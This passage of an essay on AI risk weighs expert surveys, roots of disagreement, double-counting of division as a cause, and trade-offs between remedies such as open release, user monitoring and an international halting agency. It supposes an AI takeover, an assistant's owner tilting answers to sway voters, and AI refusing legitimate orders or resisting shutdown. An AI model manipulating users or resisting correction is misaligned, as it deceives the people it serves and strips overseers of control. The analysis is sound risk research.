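Few surveys have asked experts to compare scenarios directly. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published an early one in 2021. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause, including a superintelligence taking over, war and misuse. No scenario stood out as most likely, and most respondents had little confidence in their answers. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

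The newest large survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. About 10 percent replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

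The survey's best-known question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey. The mean rose by only about two points, and because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

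This question can't tell us which of the four arguments researchers believe, because it covers catastrophe from AI by any route. Another question asked how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio gives the shares who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
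| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, authoritarian control, or growing inequality | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

These answers give only limited support to the view that AI threatens humanity chiefly by dividing it, because the researchers rated how concerned they were, not how likely an existential catastrophe was. Someone can be very worried about deepfakes because they are common and harmful without expecting them to end civilization. The scenarios about false information and manipulation also involve people who might deceive others on purpose, which is closer to misuse than to the accidental effects of ordinary assistants.

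The wording of a question can change the results a great deal. Respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such framing effects and about who chooses to answer. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk illustrates the second problem. Their median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 percent, though their question also differed slightly from the one the researchers had answered.

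The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts narrower questions for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid.

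That second figure is the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey, but the two refer to different outcomes. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, while a permanent loss of human power might not kill anybody. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about authoritarianism. If progress was rapid, the median expert saw about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a serious concentration of power, but voters or protesters might later reverse it.

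*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers only 2025 to 2030 and uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. Five risks still exceeded 10 percent with practical countermeasures: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. False information was not among the five. Together with the AI Impacts answers, this suggests that experts find false information worrying but easier to contain, or less likely to cause damage on that scale.

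A small poll from October 2026 shows why such answers are hard to use. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of the 103 AI researchers who took part thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and how it would affect society. Those risks could include terrorism, dictatorship, unemployment or division. The amplification argument depends on how much more likely a war, a pandemic or an AI takeover becomes when people are divided, and none of the results described here shows how large experts think that increase is.

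### The premises in dispute

People who disagree about AI risk often agree about what is happening now and what would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. On existential risk, they paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. Their conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

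They then looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. About 40 percent of these concerned cause and effect, 26 percent what will happen, 19 percent present facts, and 11 percent values.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever, both consider extinction unacceptable, for example. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually and thinks well-behaved AI systems will help people contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually to modify itself, and says humanity gets no second chance after an existential catastrophe. To settle their disagreement, we would need to know how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

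The same two questions matter for the other arguments. Defenses against misuse have to improve faster than the skill to attack spreads. A society has to be able to remove a dictator while the dictator still needs human helpers. The disputed causal premise in the amplification argument is that AI use makes governments less able to respond together. Historians and social scientists could study this before superintelligence exists.

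Koçak and colleagues find that arguments about AI companions depended more on what people value and what they count as a real relationship, although there were too few arguments to be sure of the difference. The same may be true of arguments that AI is an existential threat to a life worth living. Someone making this argument could agree with a forecaster of extinction on every prediction and still disagree about what matters most.

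The method has limits. One host chose the guests, and language models judged which disagreements were roots. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later comparison of arguments.

New evidence may also resolve less of the disagreement than people hope. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people with high and low estimates of the danger and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The median pair's estimates of an existential catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points. Answering one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030 or things the project's questions didn't measure.

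### Division is not a fourth cause

Much of the harm from division would come through misalignment, misuse or concentrated power, so it is misleading to ask whether division is more dangerous than those three.

In an invented example, misalignment has a 4 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, misuse 1 percent and concentrated power 2 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 6.9 percent. If division raises each chance by half, to 6, 1.5 and 3 percent, the total rises to 1 − 0.94 × 0.985 × 0.97, or 10.2 percent.

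Division accounts for 3.3 percentage points of that total, but every catastrophe in the example comes from misalignment, misuse or concentrated power. Listing division as a fourth cause with its own 3.3 percent risk would count some catastrophes twice and raise the total to 13.2 percent.

We can still ask how much the risk would fall if people eliminated one of these problems and left the rest alone:

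| Problem eliminated | Remaining risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4.5% | 5.7 |
| Division | 6.9% | 3.3 |
| Concentrated power | 7.4% | 2.8 |
| Misuse | 8.8% | 1.4 |

The reductions add up to about 13 points, more than the whole risk, so they are not shares of it. A catastrophe that needed both a misaligned AI and a divided society is counted in two rows, because removing either would have prevented it. The table can help someone decide what to work on, if they also know how hard each problem is to solve. But it doesn't show that division is a more likely cause of catastrophe than misuse.

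Only the division that AI adds should count toward the amplification argument, too. Suppose people would be divided enough without AI to make each risk 40 percent larger, and AI use raises that to 50 percent. The total without the division AI adds would be 9.5 percent, so amplification accounts for only about 0.7 of the 3.3 points. The rest comes from division that would exist without AI.

Forecasters face the same problem when they divide the risk between AI and everything else. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI. Some experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, a war in which an AI adviser misread a radar signal could count as an AI catastrophe,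 a nuclear catastrophe and a failure of diplomacy.

Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the expected losses from several dangers add up to the expected total even when the dangers depend on one another, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. But each estimate has to allow for how the dangers affect each other. For example, an estimate of the losses from a pandemic that assumes a united world would be too low for a divided one.

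### When remedies conflict

Some measures against one danger make another worse. The clearest conflict is over who gets the most capable models. Restricting access keeps them away from terrorists but gives the few people who have access an advantage over everyone else. Releasing a model openly reduces that advantage but also makes the model available to terrorists, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a single research team that underestimates the danger can decide the outcome for everybody by publishing a model that every other team would have kept private.

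A simple calculation shows why the best policy may lie between these extremes. Suppose each organization with a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of letting it cause a catastrophe through theft or misuse. Suppose also that the chance of somebody using such a model to seize power is 10 percent divided by the number of organizations that have one. The two risks then add up to about 11 percent with one organization, 6 percent with three, and 11 percent again with ten.

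The answer changes if better security lowers the chance of theft or misuse to 0.1 percent for each organization. The total risk is then about 3.6 percent with three organizations and 2 percent with ten. Protecting models from theft therefore makes it safer to share them with more organizations, which reduces the conflict between the two aims.

Developers can also restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. Most people lose nothing when a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, and those who can still get the answer gain little political power from it. General skill at hacking or strategy is much harder to restrict this way, because the same skill helps defenders, attackers and anyone planning a coup.

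Governments may restrict access for their own reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026. Such an order could keep dangerous abilities from some attackers abroad, but it also concentrates those abilities in one country and gives other governments a reason to build their own models quickly.

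Monitoring users creates another conflict. Chin lists identity checks among the measures against deliberate misuse, and a company that knows who its customers are can spot someone asking suspicious questions about pathogens. But an authoritarian government could use the same records to find out who had asked how to organize a strike. Companies could reduce this danger by keeping detailed records only for the most dangerous topics and deleting the rest.

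An assistant that everybody trusted would give people the same facts and might reduce division, but its owner would gain enormous influence. Suppose 60 percent of voters use it, and the owner tilts its answers enough to switch one in fifty of those users from one candidate to the other. The margin between the candidates would shift by 2.4 percentage points, because one candidate loses each switched vote and the other gains it. That is more than Donald Trump's popular-vote margin in 2024, which was about 1.5 points.

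People who use different assistants can still share facts. Competing assistants could draw on the same public records, such as hospital admissions during an outbreak, and let users check them. A rival could then expose an owner who distorted the numbers. This works less well for questions that people can't answer from public records, such as whether a neighboring country intends to attack.

Obedience makes an AI system easier to correct if its aims turn out to be wrong, but also more useful to a dictator. A system that refused illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues propose, might refuse a legitimate one in an emergency. A partial solution is to let AI refuse to act but never resist being switched off. A robot soldier would then refuse to storm a parliament, but its commanders could still shut it down. Someone would also have to stop the commanders from retraining it to obey.

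An international agency that could halt dangerous AI development anywhere would solve much of the problem of AI races. But anyone who took control of the agency could halt everyone else's projects and continue their own. Denying the agency any powerful AI systems would make it less useful to control, though the power to stop rivals would still be valuable.

Requiring several members to agree gives more protection. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hostile group captures any one member, and each honest member approves a necessary halt 80 percent of the time. The results depend on the voting rule, assuming that members act independently:

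| Rule | Chance that a hostile group controls the decision | Chance that honest members approve a necessary halt |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 10% | 80% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 33% |

A majority of five is less likely than a single decision-maker to be captured or to fail to approve a necessary halt. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the danger of capture, but honest members would then fail to approve two out of three necessary halts. Division weakens the majority rule too, because it makes members vote in blocs. If three of the five always follow the same powerful government, that government decides alone, and capturing it is enough to capture the agency.
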